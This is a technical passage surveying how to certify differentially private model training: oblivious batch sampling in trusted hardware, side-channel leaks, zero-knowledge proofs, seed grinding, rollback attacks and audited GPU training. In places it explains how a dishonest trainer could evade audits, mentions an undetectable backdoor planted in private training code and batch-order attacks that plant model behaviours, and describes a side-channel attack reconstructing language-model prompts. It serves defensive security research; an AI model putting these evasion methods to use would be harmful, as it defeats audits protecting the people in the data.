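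Their Algorithm 2 hides the batch sizes by hiding where each batch ends. It draws a random size for each batch from the binomial distribution that Poisson sampling implies, and keeps as many batches as fit into n entries. The scan works as before, except that the program tags each copy with both its encrypted batch number and its encrypted position in the final sequence. The program then adds dummies until there are exactly n entries, shuffles them obliviously, decrypts the positions, and sorts the entries by position non-obliviously. The batch numbers stay encrypted, and the positions reveal nothing because they are always the numbers 1 to n in random order.

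With six records, batches of sizes 1, 3 and 1 would leave room for one dummy, and batches of sizes 2, 2 and 2 would leave room for none. In both cases the operator sees a sequence of six encrypted entries and can't tell where the batches begin and end or how many there are.

The program drops any batch that does not fit, and larger batches are more likely to be dropped, so the surviving batches are slightly smaller on average than true Poisson samples. This probably does not harm privacy, but the standard Poisson accountant does not cover it, so it would need its own analysis.

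The training loop must also hide the boundaries between batches. It reads the entries one by one, decrypts each batch number inside the TEE and updates the model when the number changes. If the update causes a visible burst of writes or a pause, the operator can count the entries between updates and recover every batch size. Sasy and Ohrimenko warn about this but leave the solution to whoever writes the loop. The simplest approach would be to do the work of an update after every entry and keep the result only at a real boundary. With 60,000 records in batches of about 600, each pass would then require the work of 60,000 updates instead of about 100. That might be practical for a tiny model, but hardly for a large one.

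The padded and truncated Poisson sampling used for VaultGemma could require less computation. Every batch has the same number of entries, so the batch boundaries can be public. The program would still have to process dummy and real records in ways that are indistinguishable from outside.

### Better privacy at the same accuracy

Sasy and Ohrimenko trained small image classifiers with each method to find out whether sampling harms the model. For MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, they used a network with one hidden layer, batches of 600, a noise multiplier of 6 and 100 passes. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of objects, they privately trained only the last layers of a network already trained on a similar public dataset, with batches of 2,000. They set δ = 10⁻⁵ and averaged every result over five runs.

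| Private training | Accuracy on test images | ε |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shuffling | 94.06% | 9.39 |
| MNIST, sampling without replacement | 94.03% | 2.13 |
| MNIST, Poisson sampling | 94.10% | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, shuffling | 73.4% | 9.39 |
| CIFAR-10, sampling without replacement | 72.5% | 4.89 |

Accuracy hardly differed between methods on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 sampling lowered it by less than one percentage point. The ε for shuffling is the same for both datasets because it depends only on the noise and the number of passes. Its calculation assumes that the random order gives no privacy benefit, and the later lower bounds on shuffling suggest that this is not overly pessimistic. Part of the difference between 2.13 and 0.82 is probably due to different definitions of neighboring datasets. The accountant for sampling without replacement uses datasets that differ by replacing one record,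 while the one for Poisson sampling uses datasets that differ by adding or removing one.

If the operator saw the batches, the ε of an average MNIST record against that operator under Poisson sampling would rise back from 0.82 to about 9.39, because the record takes part in 100 of the 10,000 steps, the same number as under shuffling.

Two small image datasets are thin evidence, as one of the paper's reviewers complained, although later experiments on Criteo's advertising data also found no loss of accuracy at equal noise. A bigger gap is that Sasy and Ohrimenko used ordinary samplers in these experiments. They reasoned correctly that hiding the memory accesses doesn't affect a model's accuracy, but it does affect the running time, which they did not measure.

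### Hiding the sample and proving it

Obliviousness gives an outsider no evidence that the sampling was random. If a trainer altered Algorithm 1 so that all the templates in a pass contained the same m numbers, the program would train on the same few records repeatedly, and the stated ε would be far too low. The access pattern would still look the same as under honest sampling.

The evidence has to come from attestation of the sampler's code. An auditor who knows which program ran can check that it draws a new permutation for each template and performs both shuffles. Sasy and Ohrimenko's framework stores the finished batches encrypted outside the TEE until the training program requests them, so the auditor should also check that the program would detect it if the operator returned an old batch instead of the next one.

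The sampler needs to be oblivious only if the operator isn't trusted with the data, as with the hospitals' pooled records. Sasy and Ohrimenko also consider a data scientist who colludes with one hospital to learn about another's patients. For a company that already holds the data in readable form, an ordinary sampler in attested code is enough, as long as the list of batches doesn't reach the people who receive the model. Ge and colleagues can therefore let untrusted graphics processors handle the batches without hiding them. But if the company rents its machines from a cloud provider, the provider is an outsider and may be able to see the batches.

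A certificate could state two values of ε to deal with this. Allen and colleagues define oblivious differential privacy, which applies the usual inequality to the output and the access pattern together:

Pr[(output, pattern) on D ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[(output, pattern) on D′ ∈ S] + δ

Murakami and colleagues extend differential privacy to cover the sequence of instructions that the program executes. They use this stronger guarantee against the server's administrators and the ordinary one against everybody else, and suggest, for example, ε = 1 for the administrators and ε = 0.1 for the public.

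### Observers who can see inside the TEE

Sasy and Ohrimenko's algorithms assume that nobody can watch what the program does within its private memory. Sasy, Johnson and Goldberg concluded in *Fast Fully Oblivious Compaction and Shuffling* (2022) that this assumption no longer held. Attackers had learned to follow accesses to protected memory, first by page (4,096 bytes) and then by cache line (64 bytes), and to tell which branch a program took. The shuffle used in the 2019 framework is not oblivious against such attackers. In the worst case, they can reconstruct the shuffled order, which makes the privacy much weaker than claimed.

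The scan in Algorithm 1 has a similar weakness, because the program writes a copy only when a number is in a template. An observer who could count the checks between writes could work out all the templates, and therefore how the batches overlap.

Sasy and colleagues therefore call for full obliviousness, in which neither the memory accesses nor the instructions depend on secrets. A basic building block is the oblivious swap, which reads two records and writes both back using the same instructions whether or not it exchanges them. Their ORShuffle algorithm shuffles 16.8 million 8-byte items in 9.56 seconds, compared with 16.78 seconds for the best earlier method. Another of their methods, which works better for large items, takes 372 seconds for about a million 4 KB items.

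These timings give a rough estimate of the running time that the 2019 experiments left out. Algorithm 1 shuffles twice per pass, so a million records of 4 KB would need about 12 minutes of shuffling per pass, or 21 hours for 100 passes. Running the shuffle on eight processor cores makes it five to six times faster. The estimate excludes the scan, which would also need a fully oblivious design.

*Waks-On/Waks-Off* (Sasy, Johnson and Goldberg, 2023) presents a faster method. It sends the records through a Waksman network, a fixed arrangement of switches that each either swap two records or leave them in place. The program can choose the switch settings before it has any data. For a million 256-byte items, the remaining work takes half a second, about a fifth of ORShuffle's time. For items larger than about 1,400 bytes, the method is faster than its predecessors even with the preparation included.

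An auditor should check how the program chooses the switch settings, because setting each switch by a coin toss does not produce a uniform shuffle. A network for four records has five switches and so 32 possible combinations of settings, but four records have 24 possible orders. Since 32 isn't a multiple of 24, some orders would come up more often than others.

Reading the source code is also not enough, because compilers may introduce branches that depend on secrets when they rearrange a program to make it faster. Sasy and colleagues wrote a tool that searches the compiled program for such branches. This fits well with attestation, since the hardware measures the compiled program.

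Murakami and colleagues built a fully oblivious procedure, including the sampling, for counting how often items occur rather than for training models. For each record, the program draws a random number and uses an oblivious swap to replace the record with a blank if it isn't selected. All n places stay occupied, which hides the number of selected records. With 100 million users and 100 million possible items, their algorithms take at most 16 hours on Intel's SGX, while they estimate that running a standard private counting algorithm obliviously would take about 270 days. This works for a single sample, but training would need a new array of n places for each batch, which Sasy and Ohrimenko set out to avoid.

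Most of these shuffles were designed for SGX. Cloud companies now mainly offer TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine, known as confidential virtual machines, but these have the same problem. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the operator can still follow memory accesses by page and by cache line on AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA. All three companies regard such attacks as outside what their products protect against.

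Zhang and colleagues found a leak of this kind in a differentially private program that Google had deployed to discover new words typed on phones. The program adds noise to the count of each word and publishes only the common ones. To illustrate the leak, the researchers gave the program ten reports of web addresses, either all "normal.com" or nine "normal.com" and one "embarrassing.com". A new address adds an entry to the table of counts, so the program runs for noticeably longer to an operator watching it. On a simplified version of the program, a basic classifier told two such cases apart every time. Adding a random number of dummy entries disguised the table's length, but an attacker who examined the memory accesses in more detail could still tell the cases apart.

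Leaks can also expose the records themselves. *OTRO* (2026) describes an attack called TDXRay on an unmodified virtual machine protected by TDX. The attackers watched which vocabulary table entries a language model looked up while splitting users' prompts into tokens, and they reconstructed the text with over 90% similarity. A training program that splits text into tokens inside such a machine could leak the contents of each batch in the same way, even if it drew the batch carefully.

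On some AMD processors, even an oblivious swap can leak information, because SEV-SNP's memory encryption always turns the same content at the same address into the same ciphertext. An operator could compare the ciphertexts before and after a swap to see whether the records changed places, unless the program also encrypts them afresh. AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide the ciphertext from the operator. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead note in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) that a virtual machine can require this protection, and an auditor should check that it does.

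AMD's response, *SNPeek* (2026), points to this feature but does not promise to hide the access pattern. It advises programmers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. The attested program must therefore hide the sample from the operator.

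## Zero-knowledge certificates and the choice of random seed

If the program hides its batches from everyone, the auditor has nothing to inspect. Publishing the batches would destroy the privacy amplification, and it wouldn't prove that the trainer picked the seed at random. Suppose each batch contains 1% of the records and the trainer wants Alice's record in the first one. The trainer can try seeds until one puts her record there, which takes about 100 attempts on average, and then train with that seed. The resulting batches will pass the usual statistical tests because they come from a good random-number generator. But Alice's record was certain to be in the first batch, while the privacy accountant assumes a 1% chance.

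*Verifiable Dropout* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a problem of plausible deniability. An auditor can repeat a matrix multiplication and compare the answers, but a trainer who manipulates a random step can blame an odd result on chance. The paper mentions attacks that slow training or plant behaviours in the model just by changing the order of the batches. *VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) describes a subtler attack, in which several servers coordinate their random numbers so that each server's numbers look correct on their own but the total is biased.

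Testing the training program from outside doesn't prove that it is private either. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* that a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in any private training program. The altered program trains without privacy if one part of its input contains a valid digital signature, and otherwise behaves normally. Only someone with the signing key can trigger the backdoor, so an auditor who submits datasets and examines the resulting models will never find it.

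An auditor can, however, check how the trainer obtained the seed. Cryptographers have methods for this that don't require trusted hardware, and they also work in a TEE.

### A seed made by two parties

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor verify that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses one to certify a whole run of DP-SGD without showing the auditor the data, the model or the random numbers.

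The trainer first commits to the dataset, which means giving the auditor values that fix every record without revealing it. For each bit x of the data, the trainer holds x and a random string M, and the auditor holds a string K and a secret key Δ, such that

K = M ⊕ xΔ

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The auditor can't work out x from K, because M is random. To pass off a 0 as a 1, the trainer would have to present M ⊕ Δ instead of M, which is impossible without knowing Δ.

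The two parties then create the seed:

1. The trainer picks a random number k and sends the auditor a commitment to it.
2. The auditor picks a random number r, signs a hash of the commitment together with r, and sends back r and the signature.
3. The trainer computes the seed s = k ⊕ r and derives every random choice from it.

For example, if k is 1011 and r is 0110, s is 1101. The trainer fixed k before seeing r, so it couldn't control s. If it had seen r first, it could have picked any seed s and set k = s ⊕ r. The auditor doesn't know k, so it can't compute s and list the batches. The seed is random as long as at least one of the two parties picked its number at random.

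Finally, the trainer proves that the agreed program, run on the committed data with this seed, produces the final weights. The proof covers the formation of each batch, the gradients, the clipping, the noise, the updates and the number of steps. It also covers the auditor's signature, so the trainer can't substitute another r.

Because proofs of this kind are slow, Shamsabadi and colleagues trained only a logistic regression, roughly the last layer of a neural network, on features from a network that others had trained on public images. On CIFAR-10 the model reached 91% accuracy at ε = 0.55 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and proving the 225 training steps took about 100 hours. Stopping after 4 hours would give 80% accuracy at ε = 0.18. Proving a single clipped gradient takes about 1.5 seconds for a record with 4,096 features.

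A flawless proof can come with a wrong ε, just as a valid attestation report can, and better cryptography would not fix this. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge that the program's shuffling of the data doesn't completely match the accounting for DP-SGD, so the true ε may be several times the stated one. They also place the correctness of the accountant outside the scope of their work.

They expect that switching to Poisson sampling would be easy and add negligible overhead. But the auditor takes part in the proof and could probably infer each batch's size from the proof's length, so the program would also have to pad and truncate the batches.

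The proof also doesn't show what the trainer did to the data before committing to it. If the trainer had copied details of Alice's record into other records, the certificate would look the same.

### Quitting after seeing the seed

The trainer can still reject a seed by quitting. It knows s as soon as r arrives and can train the model without generating the proof, which takes much longer. For a similar model, Bell and colleagues needed about 3 hours for the proof and less than 20 seconds for the training. A trainer that dislikes the result could report a network failure and ask for another r.

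The definition of certified privacy that Bell and colleagues use takes failed sessions into account. If the trainer cheats, the guarantee weakens from (ε, δ) to

(ε, δ + C · γ)

where γ is the probability that the auditor rejects the proof, and C is e^ε in their protocol. At ε = 0.55, a rejection probability of 1% would add about 0.017 to a δ that should be 0.00001. The idea behind the definition is that a trainer can only cause a large violation by running a large risk of getting caught. This deters nobody if the auditor treats every failure as a glitch and starts again. The auditor should count each r it sends out as a run, whether or not a proof comes back.

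### A seed without an auditor

Confidential-DPproof needs an auditor who stays online throughout, and its proof convinces only that auditor, because it depends on the auditor's secret key. Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriDP*, wanted a proof that anyone could check later. They replace the auditor's number with a hash:

s = k ⊕ H(Com(k), context)

Here Com(k) is the commitment to k, and H is a cryptographic hash function, whose output nobody can predict without computing it. The context consists of an identifier for the training run, the step number, a batch number and the commitment to the dataset, so every step gets its own seed.

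The dataset commitment is the root of a Merkle tree, which hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, is left. A short chain of hashes can prove that a record belongs to the tree. At each step the trainer proves that the records in the batch belong to the dataset and that it computed the gradients, noise and update correctly. Each proof also verifies the previous step's proof, so the last proof covers the whole run. That proof is only 3 to 4 KB and takes 2 to 5 milliseconds to check, however long the training was.

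Producing the proof is still slow. For ResNet18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, the proof for 20 small batches took 86 minutes on one processor core. That is about 8 seconds per image, so one pass over CIFAR-10 would take nearly five days.

The basic version of Abdolmaleki and colleagues' design doesn't prevent seed grinding, although they say the design does. The trainer knows everything that goes into the formula, so before publishing anything it can pick a k, compute the seeds, train the model, look at the result and start again with another k. Their proof that the seed is unbiased assumes that the trainer picked k at random, so it doesn't cover a trainer that tries a thousand values of k and keeps the one whose result it prefers.

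A trainer needs a full proof only for the run it publishes, although the paper argues that it would have to produce one for every candidate seed. The paper allows trainers to use ordinary machine-learning software for training, so trying out a seed takes no more computation than a normal training run. If the trainer only wants unusually small noise in the first few steps, it can test seeds without training.

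Abdolmaleki and colleagues partly concede the point by recommending three further precautions for real deployments. One is to log the commitment to k publicly before training. On its own this doesn't help, since the trainer can try many values of k first and log the one it prefers. Another is to allow only one proof per training identifier, but the identifier is part of the context, so a trainer who can choose the identifier can get a new seed by changing it.

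The third precaution is to mix in public randomness, such as a number from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at regular intervals. This works if the beacon publishes the number after the trainer has logged its commitment. The number then serves the same purpose as the auditor's r.

An auditor would also have to check which formula the code uses. The paper's formal definition and its section on federated learning both omit k and compute the seed as a hash of values such as the identifier, the step number and the dataset commitment. If those values are public, anyone can recompute the noise and subtract it.

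### Batches that the seed doesn't determine

Abdolmaleki and colleagues also state that the selection of batches is publicly verifiable, but the protocol they describe shows only that every record in the batch belongs to the committed dataset and that the noise comes from the seed. It does not derive the members of the batch from the seed. Instead, the batch number goes into the hash that produces the seed, so the batch influences the seed.

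A dishonest trainer could put Alice's record into every batch, and each proof would still be valid. In Abadi and colleagues' example with 10,000 steps, this would raise her ε from about 1.26 to more than 400.

A stricter protocol would compute a pseudorandom number for each record at each step and include the record only if the number falls below a threshold set by q. The proof would have to cover the excluded records too, because otherwise the trainer could leave out some that belong in the batch. With 60,000 records and 10,000 steps, the proof would need to cover 600 million checks. In a TEE, the same rule is a few lines of code that the auditor can read.

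Bell and colleagues avoid the problem by using a training method whose privacy guarantee doesn't depend on random batches. It uses half the records in the first phase, a quarter in the second, and so on. In each phase, the trainer looks for the weights that minimise the error on those records plus a penalty for moving away from the previous weights. Because of the penalty, changing one record can shift the solution only a little, so moderate noise is enough to hide the shift.

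The trainer can search for the solution by any method and only has to prove that the gradient at the final point is close to zero, which takes one gradient per record. For MNIST, that means 60,000 gradients, and the proof took about 3 hours on a laptop. Confidential-DPproof needs about 225,000 gradients (55 batches of 4,096) and took roughly 100 hours on different hardware. The trainer and the auditor still generate the noise jointly, because a trainer working alone could also try many noise values and keep the one it preferred. The method requires a convex error function, in which every local minimum is a global minimum, so it can't be used to train a whole neural network.

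### The same problem in dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each training step. Lee and colleagues developed a way to prove that a trainer did this honestly. The auditor supplies a fresh random number, called a nonce. The trainer hashes the nonce together with the model's name, the step, the batch and the layer, signs the result with a private key, and uses a hash of the signature as the seed. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the trainer derived the dropout pattern from this seed and applied it.

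The nonce prevents the trainer from preparing seeds in advance, but the trainer can still choose among seeds by varying the signature. Lee and colleagues rely on the Ed25519 signature scheme to give only one signature per message. An honest signer does produce only one, because it computes an internal number from the key and the message, but someone checking the signature can't tell whether the signer followed this rule. A dishonest trainer can pick the internal number freely, produce thousands of valid signatures for the same message, and keep the one whose seed it prefers.

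The prototype detected every attempt to swap the seed, misstate the dropout rate or alter the data, but Lee and colleagues didn't test for multiple signatures. A true verifiable random function would prevent this if the trainer had registered its key before receiving the nonce, because it allows only one valid output for each key and input.

### What it costs to choose among runs

Suppose that one training run has probability p of producing a bad outcome, such as a model that exposes Alice. If a trainer does K runs and publishes one, the probability of publishing a bad outcome is at most K · p, because at least one of the runs must have produced it. Choosing among 1,000 runs can therefore raise a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ to as much as 10⁻². The same bound applies to choosing among seeds, since each seed gives a different run.

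*Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) describes δ as essentially the probability that the guarantee fails, so hidden runs can raise δ by the same factor. Hidden runs can also raise ε, even if the trainer only wants the most accurate model. The best of K models is poor only if all K are poor. If Alice's record makes a poor model e^ε times as likely in each run, it makes K poor models in a row e^(Kε) times as likely. The privacy loss of the published model can therefore reach Kε, the most that basic composition allows.

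Papernot and Steinke confirm that no better general bound exists for a fixed number of runs with a pure guarantee. The accounting is less severe for DP-SGD, which has a small δ. According to *The Role of Adaptive Optimizers for Honest Private Hyperparameter Selection* (2021), the privacy loss under Abadi and colleagues' accountant grows with the square root of the number of candidates.

Many trainers tune their settings without privacy protection and then do one final private run. Papernot and Steinke show with a constructed example that the settings alone can leak information about people in the data. They trained a simple classifier on 40 points, varying a setting that controls how heavily training penalises mistakes. Adding eight outliers noticeably changed the best value of that setting, so anyone who saw the chosen value could infer whether the outliers were in the data. A certificate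 for the final run would not reveal this leak.

### Choosing the best run privately

A trainer can pick the best of many runs with much less privacy loss by making the number of runs random. *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (Liu and Talwar, 2018) introduced this approach, known as private selection. The program picks one of the candidate settings at random, trains a model and scores it. It then stops with probability γ and otherwise repeats these steps. When it stops, it releases only the best model. With γ = 0.1, it does ten runs on average.

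If each run has a pure guarantee of ε, the released model has a guarantee of 3ε, however many runs there are on average. The reason is a short calculation. Let p(y) be the probability that a single run gives the result y, and b(y) the probability that it gives something better. Leaving ties aside, adding up over all possible numbers of runs gives

Pr[best = y] = γ · p(y) / (γ + (1 − γ) · b(y))²

Changing one record changes p(y) and b(y) each by a factor of at most e^ε, so the sum in brackets also changes by at most that factor. The square doubles the exponent, so the whole expression changes by a factor of at most e^(3ε).

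Papernot and Steinke reduce this to 2ε by drawing the number of runs from a logarithmic distribution instead. The corresponding formula has the same bracket without the square. However, the program stops early more often. With an average of ten runs, it stops after one run about 27% of the time, compared with 10% in Liu and Talwar's version.

Papernot and Steinke also extend the analysis to the kind of accounting that DP-SGD needs. The table applies their formula to a run protected by Gaussian noise alone, with ε = 2.45 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

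| What the trainer publishes | Guarantee if each run has pure ε | ε in the Gaussian example |
|---|---|---|
| The only run | ε | 2.45 |
| The best of a random number of runs, averaging ten (logarithmic) | 2ε | 3.74 |
| The best of a random number of runs, averaging ten (Liu and Talwar) | 3ε | 4.36 |
| The best of exactly ten runs | 10ε | 8.43 |

Private selection works only if the program draws the number of runs at random, completes all of them and releases just the winner. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) sets out the procedure in seven lines. Bell and colleagues consider it an open question how to verify private tuning efficiently. A TEE offers a fairly simple answer, because the selection loop can be part of the attested program.

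The number of runs also has to stay secret. If someone knows that the program did exactly ten runs and released the best result, the privacy guarantee against them is 10ε. A certificate should therefore omit the number, and the program should release its result at a fixed time so that nobody can estimate the number from the running time.

### Creating the seed in a TEE

A TEE can generate a random seed by itself and keep it secret from the trainer. This seems to make the auditor's contribution unnecessary. But the trainer could still run the attested program many times and show only the best certificate. The auditor's r prevents this if the program refuses to train without it:

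1. The program reads the dataset and the settings, computes a hash of both, and generates a secret number k.
2. It sends the auditor an attestation report that contains the hash and a commitment to k.
3. The auditor enters the request in a public log, and only then sends a signed random number r and the number of the log entry.
4. The program computes s = k ⊕ r and trains the model.
5. It signs a certificate with the hash of the data and settings, the log number and the hash of the final weights.

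The dataset is fixed before the seed is chosen because the seed determines which positions in the dataset are sampled. A trainer who knew which positions would be sampled most often could put Alice's record in one of them.

The number r also provides some protection if the processor's random-number generator is defective. The trainer might then be able to guess k and learn the seed, so the sample would no longer be secret, but the trainer still couldn't choose it.

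The log shows how many runs the trainer started. If it contains ten entries for the same dataset and only one certificate, the auditor should assume that the trainer saw all ten results and calculate ε accordingly. A trainer who wants to compare settings can put private selection inside the program, which then needs only one log entry.

A public beacon can replace the auditor's random number, but not the log. NIST, the US standards institute, runs a beacon that publishes 512 random bits every minute, and Bell and colleagues suggest combining it with other sources by XOR, so that one honest source is enough. The trainer must announce in advance which minute it will use, since otherwise it could pick from 1,440 numbers a day. It must also log its commitment before that minute. If it didn't, it could start a thousand copies of the program, each with its own k, and feed them all the same beacon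 value. The beacon can't be the only source of the seed, because its output is public.

### Restoring an earlier state

Long training runs crash, so programs regularly save their state to disk. A TEE encrypts and signs the saved state, but the operator owns the disk and can hand back an older copy whose signature is still valid. This is called a rollback attack, and it can be a much more efficient form of grinding than starting over.

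Suppose a program draws fresh random numbers whenever it resumes, and the trainer can see the batches, perhaps because ordinary graphics processors compute the gradients. The trainer wants Alice's record in ten particular batches, each containing 1% of the records. If the trainer can only restart the whole run, this would take about 100¹⁰ attempts. With a saved state before each of those batches, the trainer can redraw each one until it includes Alice's record, which takes about 1,000 attempts in total.

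The program can prevent this by deriving every random number from the original seed and the step number. A repeated step then gives the same batch and noise, so the trainer gains nothing by going back.

This remedy creates a new danger if anything else can change between the two attempts. If the trainer could repeat a step with the same noise but without Alice's record, subtracting one result from the other would cancel the noise and leave exactly her clipped gradient. The saved state should therefore include the hash of the dataset and settings, and the program should resume only if the current dataset and settings match that hash.

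If the operator restores an old copy of the program's state, information that must be kept can be lost. For example, if the program keeps a running total of the privacy loss for a dataset, a rollback would remove the latest runs from that total. The usual protection is a counter that can only go up, kept in tamper-resistant hardware or on a server the trainer doesn't control. The program stores the counter's value with each saved state and rejects any copy whose value is out of date. The auditor's log can serve the same purpose if it records the hash of the latest saved state. The auditor must also refuse to send a second r for the same commitment, or the trainer could restore the state from just before the first r arrived and request another.

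None of this covers experiments outside the TEE. A company that holds the data in readable form can tune its settings on an ordinary computer, without asking anyone for an r, and then do one attested run with the best settings. The log will show one entry, and the certificate will be correct for that run. An auditor can rule this out if the data owners encrypt their records and release the keys only to the attested program, as hospitals that pool their records could do. Otherwise, the trainer could tune its settings on public data and enter them in the log before it receives the private records.

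## Trusted processors that spot-check training on ordinary GPUs

A TEE can derive every batch from a seed that nobody chose, but it is usually too slow to compute the gradients for those batches. That work needs graphics processors (GPUs), and most GPUs in data centres today are outside any TEE. The trainer controls them and could train on records other than the ones the TEE selected. Ge and colleagues propose that an ordinary GPU do the work and that a TEE on the CPU check it by repeating a random tenth.

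### Where to compute the gradients

The simplest option is to run everything inside the CPU's TEE. To estimate the slowdown, Ge and colleagues timed a few training steps in a virtual machine with 64 virtual CPUs, protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, and compared them with private training on a single NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU. The TEE was 8.0 to 9.2 times slower for fine-tuning the small language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and 20 times slower for an image classifier on CIFAR-10. One pass over the MNLI dataset with the larger RoBERTa model takes 31 minutes on the GPU and would take about 4.4 hours in the TEE.

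The second option is a GPU that has its own TEE. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* lists the RTX PRO 6000, the HGX B200 and the HGX B300, and the last two can combine up to eight GPUs over encrypted connections. The manufacturer fuses a signing key into each GPU. A verification service must check the GPU's signed report and the report from the CPU's TEE before the virtual machine receives the keys to the data. For the older H100 and H200, NVIDIA offers an eight-GPU mode that leaves the connections between GPUs unencrypted to save time. VentureBeat describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, as the first system to extend this protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs.

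Attested GPUs have become much more practical for training. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models with more than 40 billion parameters on eight B200s, with and without the protection. The protection made training 10% to 13% slower with 16-bit numbers and 24% slower with 8-bit numbers, and all of the extra time went into encrypting traffic between the GPUs. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in the earlier *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, measured a much larger average slowdown of 8.68 times on four GPUs. For their largest model, GPT-2-XL, the slowdown was 41.6 times, which fell to 3.03 times when they sent the gradients in larger packets. The two studies divided the work among the GPUs differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, and both measured ordinary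 training rather than DP-SGD.

Training across several servers is harder. Asad and Grunseid did not measure it, but they explain that the protected mode blocks the direct route between a GPU's memory and the network card, so the data has to go through the CPU.

The third option is Ge and colleagues' split design, which they intend for GPUs without a TEE, such as the A100. They tested it on the RTX PRO 6000, which is on NVIDIA's list of supported products, so owners of that model could consider using it as an attested GPU instead.

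| Place of computation | Measured slowdown | Steps that trusted hardware computes or repeats |
|---|---|---|
| CPU TEE | 8.0 to 9.2 times on language tasks, 20 times on CIFAR-10 | All |
| Eight attested B200 GPUs | 10% to 13%, or 24% with 8-bit numbers | All |
| Ordinary GPU with a CPU TEE | 4.4% to 14.9% on language tasks | About one in ten |

### How the split protocol works

At the start, the TEE picks one secret seed for the batches and another for the noise. It sends the GPU the initial weights and the batch seed. Each training step then goes as follows.

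1. The GPU applies a batch function to the seed and the step number to get a list of record numbers, and fetches those records.
2. It computes a gradient for each record, clips it to length C and averages the results. It sends the TEE the list and the average, and can't change either afterwards.
3. The TEE computes the list itself and compares the two. It also rejects any average longer than C, apart from a tiny allowance for rounding.
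4. The TEE draws a hidden random coin that comes up "audit" with probability p = 0.1. If it does, the TEE recomputes the average gradient from the listed records and compares it with the GPU's answer.
5. The TEE releases the noise seed for this step. Both sides generate the same noise, add it to the average and update their copies of the model.

The TEE waits until the GPU has committed to its answer before it randomly decides whether to audit the step and releases the noise seed. Otherwise, the trainer could behave honestly on just the audited steps, or use the seed to work out the noise and subtract some of it from the gradient in advance.

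To keep traffic low, the GPU clips and averages the gradients, so it sends the TEE only one gradient per step and gets back a short seed. When the TEE audits a step, it queues the audit for background processes while training continues provisionally. The TEE issues a certificate only if every queued audit succeeds.

The audit is reliable only if the TEE can verify the contents of the records it checks. The paper treats the dataset as an input to both sides and doesn't describe a commitment to it. If the TEE fetched the audited records from a disk the trainer controls without checking them against a hash, the trainer could supply whatever records the GPU had used.

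### What the hidden coin catches

A step that the trainer has forged escapes with probability 1 − p. If the trainer forges M steps, the TEE catches at least one of them with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^M

With p = 0.1 and M = 50, this is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. It is 52% for seven forged steps and 10% for one.

The check on the record numbers does not improve these odds, because it only compares two lists. On an unaudited step, the GPU can send the correct list of 256 records but compute the gradient from 256 others, and the TEE will accept the result if the average gradient's norm is within the limit. Only the audits therefore test condition 4 for a valid ε, that the sampled batch is the one used.

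At p = 0.1, the protocol made training 4.4% to 14.9% slower than unverified private training on the same GPU, across eight combinations of language model and dataset. The pass over MNLI took 35 minutes instead of 31. Each timing covers a single pass, and the models had at most a few hundred million parameters. The trainer adjusted only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), which keeps the gradients small.

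Auditing more steps soon slows training. The CPU takes eight or nine times as long as the GPU to run a step, so at p = 0.1 the audits occupy the CPU for most of the run. At p = 0.15 the slowdown was between 11.7% and 30.2%. For CIFAR-10, where an audit takes about 20 times as long as a training step, Ge and colleagues measured a slowdown of 13.0% at p = 0.02. At that audit rate, the TEE would have only a 64% chance of catching at least one of 50 forged steps.

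The audits can run in parallel, so an auditor who wanted every step checked could ask for more CPUs. By a rough calculation, nine servers like the one in the experiment could keep up with a single GPU on the language tasks.

If an audit fails, the TEE stops the run. It can also record the failure permanently, but only if its storage is protected against rollback. Without that protection, the trainer can restart the run, and needs only 1.1 attempts on average to get one forged step through. The public log of runs described in the previous section would at least reveal the aborted attempts.

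### A swapped record can pass an audit

Even when the trainer is honest, the GPU and CPU don't compute exactly the same gradient, because they add numbers in different orders and round at different points. Clipping can magnify a small difference. If the TEE required exact agreement, it would abort every honest run, so it has to allow some disagreement, which a dishonest trainer can exploit.

Ge and colleagues use two running totals, which they call ledgers, to limit the differences the TEE accepts over a run. For RoBERTa, the TEE accepts a difference of up to 0.0016C on an audited step, but adds it to the first ledger and aborts the run if the total exceeds 0.088C. If the difference is larger, the TEE repeats the calculation with more precise arithmetic and accepts a difference of up to 0.0119C. The second ledger counts these cases, and the TEE aborts the run at the 26th. It immediately rejects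 any difference above 0.0119C.

These limits are loose compared with the influence of one record. The RoBERTa runs use batches of 256, so replacing one record's clipped gradient with another's changes the average by at most 2C/256, or 0.0078C, which is below the upper limit of 0.0119C. A trainer who replaces someone else's record in a batch with Alice's will therefore normally pass even if the TEE audits that step, and the TEE will only add one to its count.

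Suppose the trainer puts Alice's record in the first 150 batches of a run on QQP, a dataset of 363,846 question pairs. The TEE would audit about 15 of those batches. In the one run that Ge and colleagues checked completely, 22 honest steps would also have needed the more precise calculation, and the TEE would audit about two of them. The number of audited steps needing that calculation would stay at 25 or below about 98% of the time. Alice's record would be used in about 160 steps instead of 10. With the paper's noise multiplier of 0.646 and δ of 10⁻⁶, the standard formula for Gaussian noise gives an ε of about 270 for the 150 added steps, compared with the stated 2.

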